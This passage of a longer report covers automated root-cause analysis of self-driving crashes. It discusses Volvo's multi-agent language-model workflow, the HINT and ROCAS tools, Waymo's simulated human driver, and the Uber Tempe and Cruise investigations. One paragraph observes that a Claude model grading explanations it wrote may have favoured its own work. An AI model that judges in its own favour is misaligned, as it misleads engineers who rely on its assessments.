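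The workflow first rewrites the ticket to include only the symptoms and stores the reporter's theory separately. It searches the logs for the last normal moment and the first error. Ordinary programs then pick out unusual signals and events, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Doing this once for everyone cut the median cost per incident from about $21 to $8.69.

Four analysts then work in parallel, each in a separate session. One builds a fault tree, which breaks the failure down into possible causes and their combinations. Another looks for alternatives by comparing when and where the problem occurred with when and where it could have occurred but didn't. The third traces messages through the code, and the fourth looks for recent changes that might have introduced the fault. If the ticket contained a theory, a fifth analyst looks for evidence for and against it, and the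 other four never see it.

Each analyst must give an explanation precise enough to be proved wrong and list the evidence against it, or report that it found none. The workflow merges explanations that describe the same mechanism. Another language model then rates each resulting explanation, and a fixed formula combines the ratings with the number of analysts that reached that explanation.

The researchers keep the theory separate to avoid anchoring, the tendency to fix on an early theory and neglect alternatives. In their first experiments, a single agent tended to adopt the reporter's suspicion or settle for the first plausible explanation. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied this in cloud software in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six openly available language models and had a stronger model label the reasoning mistakes in about 3,000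 of them. Diagnoses that showed anchoring were at least 45% less likely to be correct, and so were those that failed to revise a claim after contrary evidence. Harder faults might cause both anchoring and wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that anchoring caused the errors.

A single agent can also fail in ways other than anchoring. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examines 100 cases in which a single language model misdiagnosed a cloud failure. In 57, the model stopped before it reached the cause. In 35, it came across the cause but ranked it too low, and in eight it saw evidence of the cause but left it out of the answer.

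Volvo's researchers tested the workflow on 12 past incidents whose fixes they knew, using a copy of the code from just before each fix. For comparison, they gave a single agent the same language model and tools:

| | Workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right module in the top three explanations | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right file in the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Right function in the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
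| Right file in the first explanation | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The workflow located the fault more precisely than the single agent in four incidents, less precisely in two and equally well in six. The researchers note that a gap of two cases could be chance. They didn't test pooling the answers from nine runs of the single agent, which would cost the same as one run of the workflow. Either option costs very little compared with an engineer's time.

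One incident shows how keeping the reporter's theory separate from the facts can help. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The truck searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and it had briefly exceeded its limit, which switched the search off and kept it from detecting the edge. The reporter noticed the excess speed but blamed the speed control. The single agent followed the reporter and blamed the braking in all three of its explanations. In the workflow, the analyst with the fault tree had the fact about the speed but not the reporter's theory, and it found the real cause.

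In another incident, only the analyst that received the reporter's theory produced an explanation that both human experts gave the top score, so discarding the theory would have lost that explanation.

These are two of 12 cases, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the theory, because the single agent also lacked the other analysts. In a third incident, the single agent saw a misleading theory and mostly ignored it. Guesses can also get past the separation if a reporter phrases them as observations ("the truck braked too late") and the rewriting step leaves them in.

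### Four analysts, one language model

In the ramp incident, the workflow ranked the correct explanation third because only one analyst had found it. The ranking formula counts agreement among analysts as support for an explanation, so the value of the ranking depends on how independent the analysts are.

Suppose an analyst names a mechanism half the time when it is the true cause and a tenth of the time when it is only a plausible wrong answer. The likelihood ratio is 5, so one analyst's answer multiplies the odds that the mechanism is the cause by 5. Three independent analysts who give the same answer multiply the odds by 125, but if the three always answer alike, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 5. Volvo's analysts use the same language model and read the same timeline and background notes. If the timeline leaves something out, as it may when a message is missing or a value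 stays in its usual range, they can all miss it.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how reliable a language model's answers are when they agree with each other. In the study, 53 people each put difficult questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full-sized model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. For 28% of the questions, everyone who tried them got a confident wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. GPT-4.1 is much older than the model that Volvo used, and these were exam questions, so the percentages won't carry over. But the study shows that a model can repeat the same mistake when the prompts differ.

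Volvo's analysts each follow a different method, so they differ by more than the wording of their prompts. *DIANOIA* (2026) concedes that language models from the same family share weaknesses, but argues that giving them different roles can make their successes less correlated. Lower correlation makes it more likely that at least one analyst finds the cause. If two analysts each find it with probability *p*, and the correlation between their successes is *ρ*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)² − *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.5, that is 75% for independent analysts and 60% for a correlation of 0.6.

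Volvo's analysts work in separate sessions and can't see each other's answers. This removes one source of correlation, because language-model agents tend to go along with the majority when they interact, according to evidence cited in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026). Separate sessions can't fix weaknesses that come from training.

Using models from different companies might help more. In a rare-disease case in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), a team of OpenAI models missed the diagnosis through several rounds of discussion. A mixed team got it right after a Google model suggested it. But this single case was chosen to illustrate a success, and models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to give the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong.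 Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Volvo's results don't show how strongly agreement between analysts indicates that an explanation is correct. Two or more analysts contributed to eight of the nine best-ranked explanations that an expert accepted. But the ranking formula favours explanations with several contributors, so they would be common in the top three even if agreement had no bearing on correctness. The researchers don't report how many of the rejected explanations also had several contributors, which would be the useful comparison.

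The ranking did only moderately well. One expert accepted the top-ranked explanation in seven of the nine incidents where that expert accepted any, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order. For the other expert, the ranking did no better than a random order. Across all 36 explanations, the correlation between the workflow's score and the experts' ratings was 0.02, although the researchers caution that the scores aren't comparable between incidents. Agreement between analysts seems a reasonable guide to what engineers should check first, but three analysts giving the same explanation shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

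### Deciding whether an explanation is right

Of the same two experts, one accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents and the other in four. Both were engineers on the driving-software team, knew the fix, saw the same text and used the same five-point scale. A score of 4 meant that the explanation identified the right defect, even if it got the mechanism partly wrong. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

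The two experts mostly differed in how strict they were. The stricter one never accepted an explanation that the other rejected, and scored explanations about half a point lower on average. With only one expert, the study could have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%, depending on which expert scored the explanations.

Checking whether the tool named the right file avoids this problem but doesn't show whether its explanation is right. In three incidents, the workflow pointed to a file or module that the fix changed, but both experts rejected its explanations. In another, both experts accepted its first explanation although it matched none of the changed code, perhaps because the fix was spread over 17 files. Assigning responsibility requires a correct explanation, so HINT's Class@5 score and Volvo's file counts probably overstate how well the tools would do for that purpose.

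Using language models as judges didn't resolve the disagreement. An OpenAI model accepted an explanation in five incidents. The Claude model that had written the explanations accepted one or more in nine incidents, the same nine as the more lenient expert. That agreement could reflect sound judgement or a preference for its own work.

The timeline was easier to judge. Each expert thought it narrowed the search to the right area or better in nine of the 12 incidents, and neither ever found it misleading. Both experts found the timeline useful even in two incidents where they rejected every explanation.

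### Injected faults and real ones

Injected faults are useful because researchers know the cause in advance, but they tend to make the test easier. In one of ACAV's eight broken versions of Apollo, the prediction module marks every road user as one to ignore. ACAV's first check looks for that mark, and ACAV scored 100% on this fault. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their injected faults don't reflect real ones, though they think the resulting crashes are similar.

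HINT's injected faults include reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds. These small, local changes can look wrong even to a reader who knows nothing about the failure. Real repairs are often larger. The mapping study cites an average of 104 changed lines per repair in one collection of driving-software bugs. Consistent with this, when Zheng and colleagues told Claude Code which module was faulty, it ranked the right class first for 57% of the injected faults but for only one of the nine real bugs.

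Tools that start from the recording, however, did better on real bugs than on injected faults. HINT found the faulty class for 78% of the real bugs and 67% of the injected faults, and Claude Code found it for 56% and 29%. Nine real bugs are too few to say much, but the language models may also have seen some of the fixes in training. The bugs come from Apollo's public history, and the fix for the overtaking bug dates from 2017. The models can't have seen faults that researchers had just invented. Volvo's code is private, and its researchers also removed all later changes from the copy that the analysts searched, so their 12 incidents are probably the least affected by this problem.

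None of these tests includes crashes in which the software worked as intended. Every HINT case contains a fault by design, and each of Volvo's 12 incidents ended in a fix. In a real crash, the car may simply have had too little room to stop, as Waymo says of Santa Monica. A tool that always reports a software fault would do well on these tests but would be wrong about that kind of crash. Nobody has measured how often the three tools report faults in working software.

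### What replaces the system model

All three tools still rely on some description of how the driving system should behave, but the description is looser than a finite state machine:

| | Gladyshev's search | ACAV | HINT | Volvo workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the system model | States and events that an investigator writes down | Traffic rules and the geometry of the planned path | The order of the modules, design documents and source code | Source code, notes on the truck's software, and checks of geometry and timing |
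| Explanations it considers | Every run that the model allows | Five types of event | Those that a language model proposes | Those that four or five analysts propose |
| What happens to a bad explanation | The program rejects it if no run fits | ACAV doesn't report the event | A language model judges that the evidence contradicts it | It ranks lower |
| Tested on | Small examples such as the printer | 1,316 simulated crashes | 72 simulated failures | 12 past incidents |

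The tools handle much larger problems than the printer and the seven-step crash. HINT narrows the search from a whole driving system to a few classes, and Volvo's workflow processes gigabytes of data for less than nine dollars. Neither needs anyone to write an inverse transition function.

These tools lose the guarantee of a complete search. The search of the seven-step crash could prove that a fault occurred between detection and command, but a list of three plausible explanations can't, because the true one may be missing. A language model's rejection of an explanation is also weaker than a contradiction. Another investigator can repeat Gladyshev's search and get the same result, but HINT's rejections depend on a model's judgement.

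ACAV is closer to the formal method, because it always gives the same answer for the same recording and an engineer can check each step by hand. But its list of causes is fixed and very short. It has no event type for a tracker that restarts, so in the seven-step crash it could at best have reported E4 as a prediction or planning error. It also needs the planning messages, and the planner's log from that crash was lost, whereas the formal search could still use the other three logs.

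Engineers could combine the two approaches by letting language models propose explanations and a program check them. In Volvo's workflow, each analyst already lists the predictions that follow from its explanation. For the ramp incident, an engineer could write the correct explanation as `$ (speed above the threshold and terrain search off, 1, infinitum)(truck at the edge, 1, 0)`. If the recording includes the speed and the state of the terrain search, a program can check this sequence without a full system model. The reporter's theory would need a separate sequence, such as one in which the truck receives a command to slow down but doesn't. The check could reject some explanations without relying on a language model's judgement or on how many analysts agreed, but it couldn't show that the list of explanations was complete.

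## Can replaying a crash show what caused it?

In the seven-step crash, E3 fits every surviving log, but its tracker restart made no difference because the planner's hold would have kept the brakes off anyway. An event can fit all the evidence, and even have happened, without being a cause. To call it a cause, an investigator needs to know what would have happened without it.

In the counterfactual test, investigators change one thing, keep the rest the same, and see whether the crash still happens. If it doesn't, the crash depended on that thing. The seven-step model can't complete this test because it covers whether the brakes were on but not where the car would have stopped. Investigators can instead use replay, which means running the incident again in simulation from recorded data, first unchanged and then with one thing altered.

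The test can fail when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the crash. Suppose the planner held back its commands and the brakes were also broken, which is consistent with the surviving logs. Removing the hold doesn't prevent the crash because the brakes still don't work, and repairing the brakes doesn't prevent it because they still receive no command. The test therefore wrongly rules out both faults. We can instead test each fault with the other already repaired, or look for the smallest set of changes that prevents the crash, which here means fixing both faults. Both methods require somebody to suspect the second fault.

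The test also identifies too many causes. The Santa Monica collision would not have happened if the car had taken another street, but nobody would report the choice of street as a software fault. Any practical version of the test needs a rule about which changes to consider.

### Rebuilding the scene

To replay a crash, investigators need to know where everyone was, how fast they were moving and what the road looked like. An automated vehicle's recording supplies much of this. Without such a recording, investigators work from a written report, a sketch and perhaps a few seconds of data from event data recorders. Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of this work.

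Even choosing the right data can be difficult, because one impact may leave several overlapping records in the same car. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage system for this task. First, a language model that reads images combines the scene diagram with the crash description, and uses the text where the two conflict. Then a model designed for multi-step reasoning compares that account with the recorder data to identify the striking vehicle, the struck vehicle and the record from each that best matches the first collision. Its instructions include five rules for reading the data, one of which is that time zero in a record is when the recorder triggered, which may not be the moment of impact.

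Xu and colleagues tested the system on 277 rear-end crashes from an NHTSA database, all involving a car in front that had slowed down. They ran each crash five times with each of three reasoning models, and the system got all four answers right in all 4,155 trials. However, 238 of the crashes had only one record per impact, and human analysts got all of those right too. On the other 39, which were harder, two traffic-safety researchers with no training in crash reconstruction made 72 correct judgements out of 78 (92.31%). The same two researchers later agreed on the reference answers, so their score measures how often their first judgements matched their final ones. Nobody compared the system with a qualified reconstructionist.

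Repeating the second stage on those 39 crashes produced four errors in 1,170 trials, all in one crash. Without the five rules, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.5%. These are good results for a narrow task. The system finds the right few seconds of data but doesn't work out how the cars moved.

*TRACER* attempts the movement itself. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start with a crash report, the road layout, the point of impact and clues about which sides of the vehicles touched. A language model proposes an explicit hypothesis for each vehicle, made up of ten points on its path, from the approach to the collision, and a speed profile. A checker then looks for conflicts. A language model judges whether the hypothesis matches the report, while ordinary programs test it against the lanes, the point of impact and the physics of driving. One of these tests compares the length of the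 path with the distance that the speeds imply:

`speed error = |path length / distance implied by the speeds − 1|`

If the path is 60 metres long but the speeds would carry the car only 45 metres, the error is 0.33. A third component, the refiner, then edits only the faulty part of the hypothesis. The loop runs up to three times.

On 1,000 real crashes, the reconstructed positions were 4.54 metres from the reference positions on average, about the length of a car. The average error was 4.98 metres for the best earlier method and 6.29 metres for PC-Crash, an established reconstruction program. Speeds were off by an average of 4.92 metres per second (11 mph), about two-thirds of the Waymo car's speed as it approached the girl. The reconstructed vehicles collided in 88% of cases and hit each other on the reported sides in 57%.

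Removing TRACER's loop of checking and revising raises the average position error only from 4.54 to 4.84 metres, though the estimated point of impact worsens more. Removing its memory of 5,217 earlier crashes, from which it retrieves the five most similar, raises the error to 6.09 metres. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from similar past crashes. Relying on them is sensible when the crash report gives little detail, but it is a poor way to test an unusual explanation, because the reconstruction will lean towards the usual one. Guan and colleagues describe TRACER as an aid to experts and say that it should not assess liability by itself.

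### ROCAS and the red truck

ROCAS works with an automated driving system's own messages, so it has far more to go on. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, turn the counterfactual test into a formal definition. They treat a run as a function *E* of the software's settings *C*, the map objects and weather *M*, and the starting states *A* of the car and other road users:

`E(C, M, A) = crash`

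`E(C, M + ΔM, A + ΔA) = no crash`

`E(C + ΔC, M, A) = no crash`

The second line defines the crash's trigger as the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash. The third defines the "misconfiguration" as the smallest change to the settings that prevents it. The car's approach must also stay almost the same as in the original run until shortly before the crash, because otherwise an engineer could prevent any crash by parking the car.

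Their main example is LAV, an open-source driving system that won a 2021 competition in simulated driving. LAV stopped without warning in the middle of a roundabout, where another car could have run into the back of it. ROCAS investigates in four phases:

1. It replays the incident in a simulator, using the recorded positions of the car and the other road users.
2. It leaves the software alone and searches for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the stop. It can move vehicles, change their speed or colour, switch traffic lights and alter the weather, and it favours things that are close to the car and in front of it. When ROCAS removes a red truck from the road ahead, LAV drives on.
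3. It compares the messages from the two runs, with and without the truck, to find the module that diverged first. Here it is perception.
4. It puts the truck back and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the stop.

LAV uses its camera images to estimate the probability that it should brake, and it brakes hard if the estimate exceeds 0.1. From one angle, the truck looked enough like a red light to push the estimate to about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lets LAV through the roundabout, though Feng and colleagues list a smaller increase, to 0.2, in their summary of results. Raising LAV's maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h makes no difference.

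Comparing messages in the third phase is difficult because two runs never match exactly. ROCAS scores each pair of messages from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, averaging over the fields at each level. If a planning message has a matching lane number and a ten-point trajectory in which four points differ completely, the score is (0 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.2. Any difference in a number counts in full, however small, which probably explains why the scores are high even when nothing is wrong. In one Apollo crash, prediction messages typically differed by 29% and planning messages by 13% before the runs diverged. ROCAS therefore looks for sudden jumps above each channel's usual level.

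In that crash, Apollo hit a slowly moving car that it had classified as stationary. The control messages jumped at 7.1 seconds, planning at 7.0 and prediction at 4.5. The vehicle-state messages had jumped at 1.5 seconds, but ROCAS only links jumps that are at most three seconds apart, so it excluded that one and selected the prediction module. The other car had been moving at 0.98 metres per second, just under the 0.99 threshold below which Apollo's prediction module treated vehicles as stationary. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 prevented the crash. ROCAS works best in cases like this, where the setting it finds also explains the mistake.

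The third phase finds the module first, which cuts the search through Apollo's 1,114 settings by 86% on average. Without that phase, a search through all the modules found nothing in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated crashes and emergency stops from earlier research, which they grouped into 12 types. It found a trigger for all 12 types and a relevant setting for ten. In one of the other two types, vehicles hit a stationary Apollo car from the side or behind. In the other, LAV had no possible route and wandered off the road. No setting could have helped in either case, which suggests that the software lacked a feature. These two types cover only seven of the 144 cases. Three Apollo types account for 116 cases, or 81%, so the overall results depend heavily on a few types.

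### When the change that works isn't the fault

ROCAS finds changes that prevent a crash. Whether they put right what was wrong is a separate question, and the results differ a good deal:

| What went wrong | Change to the scene that prevents it | Change to a setting that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo hit a slow car that it took for a stationary one | Raise the other car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Lower the speed below which a vehicle counts as still from 0.99 to 0.5 |
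| Apollo failed to yield to a car turning left | Lower the other car's speed from 6 to 4 m/s | Lower the yield distance from 5 to 2 |
| Apollo hit a truck that was sliding on a wet road | Turn the truck by 10 degrees | Raise the safety buffer from 0.1 to 1 |
| LAV stopped for a red truck | Remove the truck | Raise the brake threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light | Turn the light green | Raise the brake threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 |

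The last change prevents the stop, but it would also make LAV ignore any red light for which its braking estimate was below 0.9. The fault was that LAV read a light meant for other traffic, and changing the threshold only suppresses the consequences. Even for the red truck, it is debatable whether the threshold of 0.1 was too low or the camera model's estimate of 0.2 was too high.

The sliding truck is the clearest case, because Feng and colleagues went on to read the code. Apollo represents each vehicle as a box and checks whether the box overlaps Apollo's path. The code pointed the truck's box in the direction the truck was traveling. But the truck was skidding, so its body pointed elsewhere, and part of it stuck out of the box into Apollo's path. A larger safety buffer hid the error by making Apollo more cautious about everything. Using the truck's actual heading corrected the error, and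 the car then stopped and waited. ROCAS had found in its second phase that turning the truck prevented the crash, which was a useful clue, but a person had to trace it to the code.

Feng and colleagues checked whether their new settings caused new problems by testing them on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and every new setting did better than the old one. This was an easy test, though, because they had chosen the settings to prevent those same crashes. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the general problem of an automatic repair fitting its test cases so closely that it causes new faults elsewhere.

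ROCAS can only attribute a crash to a setting, even when the cause is a software error. HINT would complement it, because rerunning the crash with the suspect code corrected is a much better test of HINT's answer than a language model's judgement. ROCAS also can't explain a crash that either of two faults in different modules would have caused, because it searches one module's settings at a time and no change within one module would prevent the crash. For a driving system that is a single neural network with no separate modules, ROCAS can identify a trigger but not a fault.

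### A model human in the same position

Replay can also change the driver. Waymo's figure of 14 mph for an attentive human in Santa Monica, against under 6 mph for its own car, came from a counterfactual test with a simulated human at the wheel. Waymo did not name the model. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, connects the claim to NIEON, Waymo's model of a driver who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. (Philip Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles.)

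Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain how NIEON works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, and say that no such consistently attentive driver exists. The first part of the model estimates when the driver responds. In traffic there is often no obvious moment from which to measure reaction time, so the model measures it from when surprising evidence first appears, an idea that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops further. The longer the evidence takes to become unmistakable, the later the response. The second part brakes or swerves as people did in real crashes and near-crashes, with deceleration building up to 8.3 metres per second squared.

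Waymo tested its own software and NIEON in simulated versions of 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided ten. Waymo's system cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON cut it by 84%.

A rough calculation shows what the Santa Monica figures depend on. Suppose that both drivers brake at a constant 8 metres per second squared and that the girl is in the same place each time. To slow from 17 to 6 mph, the Waymo car must have started braking about 3.2 metres before the point of impact. To slow from 17 to 14 mph, the human must have started about 1.2 metres before it. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2 metres between those points in about a quarter of a second. The whole difference between 14 mph and 6 mph therefore comes from a quarter of a second in response time, and small changes to the assumptions move the result:

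| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's system | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Model human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Model human, 0.1 seconds quicker | 17 mph | About 12 mph |
| Model human, 0.1 seconds slower | 17 mph | About 16 mph |
| Any driver who brakes where Waymo's system did | 15 mph | Stops just short |

The middle rows matter because a person at Waymo marks the start and end of the surprise by hand, following written guidelines, when fitting the response-time model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) adds that changing one number in the model is roughly like choosing a quicker or slower part of the human population. That is reasonable for a company setting its own pass mark, but it means that the "fully attentive human driver" depends on Waymo's choices as well as on measurement. Waymo's general point holds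 in all of these rows, since none of the model humans does better than its car from the same speed.

The last row changes the car's approach speed instead of its reaction. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a section with a 15 mph limit. The car was within the limit, but by this arithmetic the same reaction at 15 mph would have avoided hitting the girl. A car doing 15 mph would also have had slightly longer to react.

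NIEON can't produce that result because, by design, it takes over only when the conflict begins, at the speed and position Waymo's system had at that moment. Scanlon and colleagues separate avoiding a conflict, which includes managing places where somebody may be hidden from view, from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and they use NIEON only for the second. So Waymo's 14 mph figure estimates how a human would have done after the car was already passing a line of stopped cars at 17 mph.

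Koopman objects that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before the child became visible, since a child stepping out at school drop-off time is an ordinary event. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken another route altogether. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video so others could see what the child was doing before she emerged. NHTSA is investigating how cautiously the car approached, and noted that a crossing guard and other children were nearby. Koopman and Waymo can both be right, because they change different things about the crash. But Waymo's figure doesn't show whether the car approached cautiously enough, and calling the crash proof of a "material safety benefit" ignores that question.

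Tests of other driver models also give reason for caution. European rules for automated lane-keeping include two models of a "competent and careful" human driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both in reconstructions of 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in front. The simulations removed the real driver's braking, held the car's speed constant and let each model respond. One model braked later than the real drivers and crashed three times, while the other generally braked much earlier than they had. A company could therefore look better or worse than a "careful human" depending on which model it used. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model, because near-crashes are by definition events in which the real driver avoided a crash. Neither model is NIEON, but Waymo's figure would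 be more convincing if NIEON were also tested on events where we know what attentive people did.

### How closely a rerun matches the crash

All of these tests assume that the simulation would have behaved as the world did. The first doubt is whether simulated sensors match real ones. Scanlon and colleagues write that Waymo's simulator imitates each sensor's range, field of view and noise, and adds the software's processing delays. They set every delay at a value that the real module exceeds only 5% of the time, which puts their own system at a disadvantage. ROCAS relies on a simulator's rendering of the scene. LAV's mistake depended on how red a truck looked from one angle, and a slightly different shade or reflection might have kept the estimate under 0.1. This wasn't a problem in Feng and colleagues' tests, because their crashes came from simulators, but it would be for a real crash. They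 tested no real crashes, since companies rarely release the data.

Like ACAV, ROCAS rebuilds the scene from the messages that the driving system recorded, so the replay includes any perception errors. If the perception system missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian will not appear in the replay. Rebuilding the scene from the raw images and lidar data avoids this but is slower.

Software may also behave differently when it is rerun. At the fault rates used earlier, with restarts in 10% of steps, the faults that keep the brakes off in the seven-step crash would recur in only about six reruns out of 100. The crash would probably not happen whatever an engineer changed, so the change would appear to have prevented it. The unchanged replay therefore has to reproduce the crash reliably before a replay with a change can show much about the cause. Even if the unchanged replay reproduces the crash 98%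 of the time, an engineer who tests 50 irrelevant changes once each has a 64% chance of seeing at least one appear to prevent it.

Engineers can remove some of this randomness by playing the recorded messages back into a single module. A planner that receives exactly the perception messages from the day of the crash will usually do something close to what it did then. However, its decisions no longer affect its inputs. In real driving, according to the mapping study, each module's output changes the next sensor input, hundreds or thousands of times in one incident. If engineers alter the planner and it brakes during replay, the recorded pedestrian will still approach as though the car hadn't braked.

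Other road users raise the same difficulty. In Olleja and colleagues' simulations, the car that cuts in completes its original path whatever the car behind does. This is probably close to the truth over the last second of an emergency, because people can't do much in that time. Earlier than that, it is a guess. If the Waymo car had slowed 50 metres earlier, the girl might have crossed in front of it, waited, or stepped out just as it arrived.

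This is the practical reason ROCAS and NIEON both keep the approach fixed and change only what comes after it. Fixing the approach makes the simulation more trustworthy, but it also rules out any explanation in which the car was going too fast for the street before there was anything to react to.

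## What have logs settled in real crashes?

Most of the tools described so far have been tried only on simulated crashes. Investigators of real crashes have to work with whatever data the car saved. In the best-documented cases, they could also test a public explanation that someone had given before anyone had read the logs properly.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with the wrong label

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

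Early accounts suggested that the crash had been hard to avoid. The woman was crossing in the dark, away from any crosswalk, and she appears in the car's dashcam video only about two seconds before the impact. The sensors might also have missed her, or the brakes might have failed. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet test drivers used to note unusual events.

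The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the driving system's record of the last 5.6 seconds, along with video of the operator. In steps of a tenth of a second, with "unknown" for the system's label "other", the record becomes:

| Source | Observation sequence |
|---|---|
| Object label | `(vehicle, 4, 0)(unknown, 10, 0)(vehicle, 4, 0)(vehicle or unknown, 12, 0)(bicycle, 11, 0)(unknown, 3, 0)(bicycle, 12, 0)` |
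| Predicted path | `(clear of the car, 41, 0)(partly in its way, 3, 0)(fully in its way, 12, 0)` |
| Emergency response | `(none, 44, 0)(braking suppressed, 10, 0)(gentle slowdown planned, 2, 0)` |
| Camera facing the operator | `(looking down, 44, 4)(looking at the road, 8, 4)` |

The camera's durations are loose because the NTSB gives them only as "about" five seconds and one second.

The logs rule out the explanation that the sensors missed the pedestrian. Radar detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the impact. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and it predicted her path badly because it kept changing her label. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and previous positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and usually treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a little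 longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

The software recognised an emergency 0.3 seconds later. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The software then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called action suppression, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to step in. When the pause ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds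 before the impact, at 39 mph.

The car would probably have hit her even without the pause. If the software had braked as hard as its limits allowed from the moment it recognised the emergency, a rough calculation puts the impact speed at about 30 mph, because braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph. To avoid her within those limits, the software would have had to predict her path sooner.

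### Records from outside Uber's software

The dashboard video was a poor guide to what a person could have seen. NTSB investigators went to the site at the same time of night and found visibility much better than in the video. Four days after the crash, the police placed an officer in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, along the woman's likely path. Another officer drove the same SUV towards the first officer and could see her from 194 metres short of the impact site. The test shows that the woman was visible from there, but the officer driving was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, and a driver at 44 mph might not have noticed her.

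The NTSB allowed for this by assuming that an attentive driver would have seen her only when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. It estimated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have prevented the crash. This estimate looks cautious because it seems to subtract the car's stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, although the car would have taken longer to reach her once it was braking. Stopping from the car's speed takes about 22 metres, so the driver had nearer 2.6 seconds to start braking.

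The tablet's log contradicted what the operator said. It showed that she hadn't touched the tablet in the last 19 minutes and that nothing on it had needed her input. The camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone was out of view, but a streaming provider's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

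The investigators found no relevant mechanical defect in the car, and the driving system had reported no sensor failures. They also compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from Volvo's control modules, and the two agreed. This was a useful check because Uber had supplied most of the evidence about its own software.

The remaining explanation combined software that recognised the danger late, a design that left emergencies to the operator, and an operator who wasn't watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's management of safety as a contributing factor. The log doesn't establish that ranking, since a change to any of the three might have saved the pedestrian. The investigators also couldn't determine whether the pedestrian had failed to see the car or had expected it to slow down.

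Two companies then tried the counterfactual test. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk. Assuming ideal sensors, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. Because Uber replaced the whole software version, the rerun doesn't show which change prevented the collision.

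Uber supplied the dataset and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor data and the car's movements. Investigators read the output themselves and wrote the timeline. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists NTSB investigator Ensar Becic as chairman of the group responsible for this part of the inquiry.

### San Francisco: a front impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company had told regulators, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

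On the first night, news reports blamed the Cruise car for the crash, while Cruise blamed the Nissan's driver, who had fled. Cruise staff drafted a note for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman.

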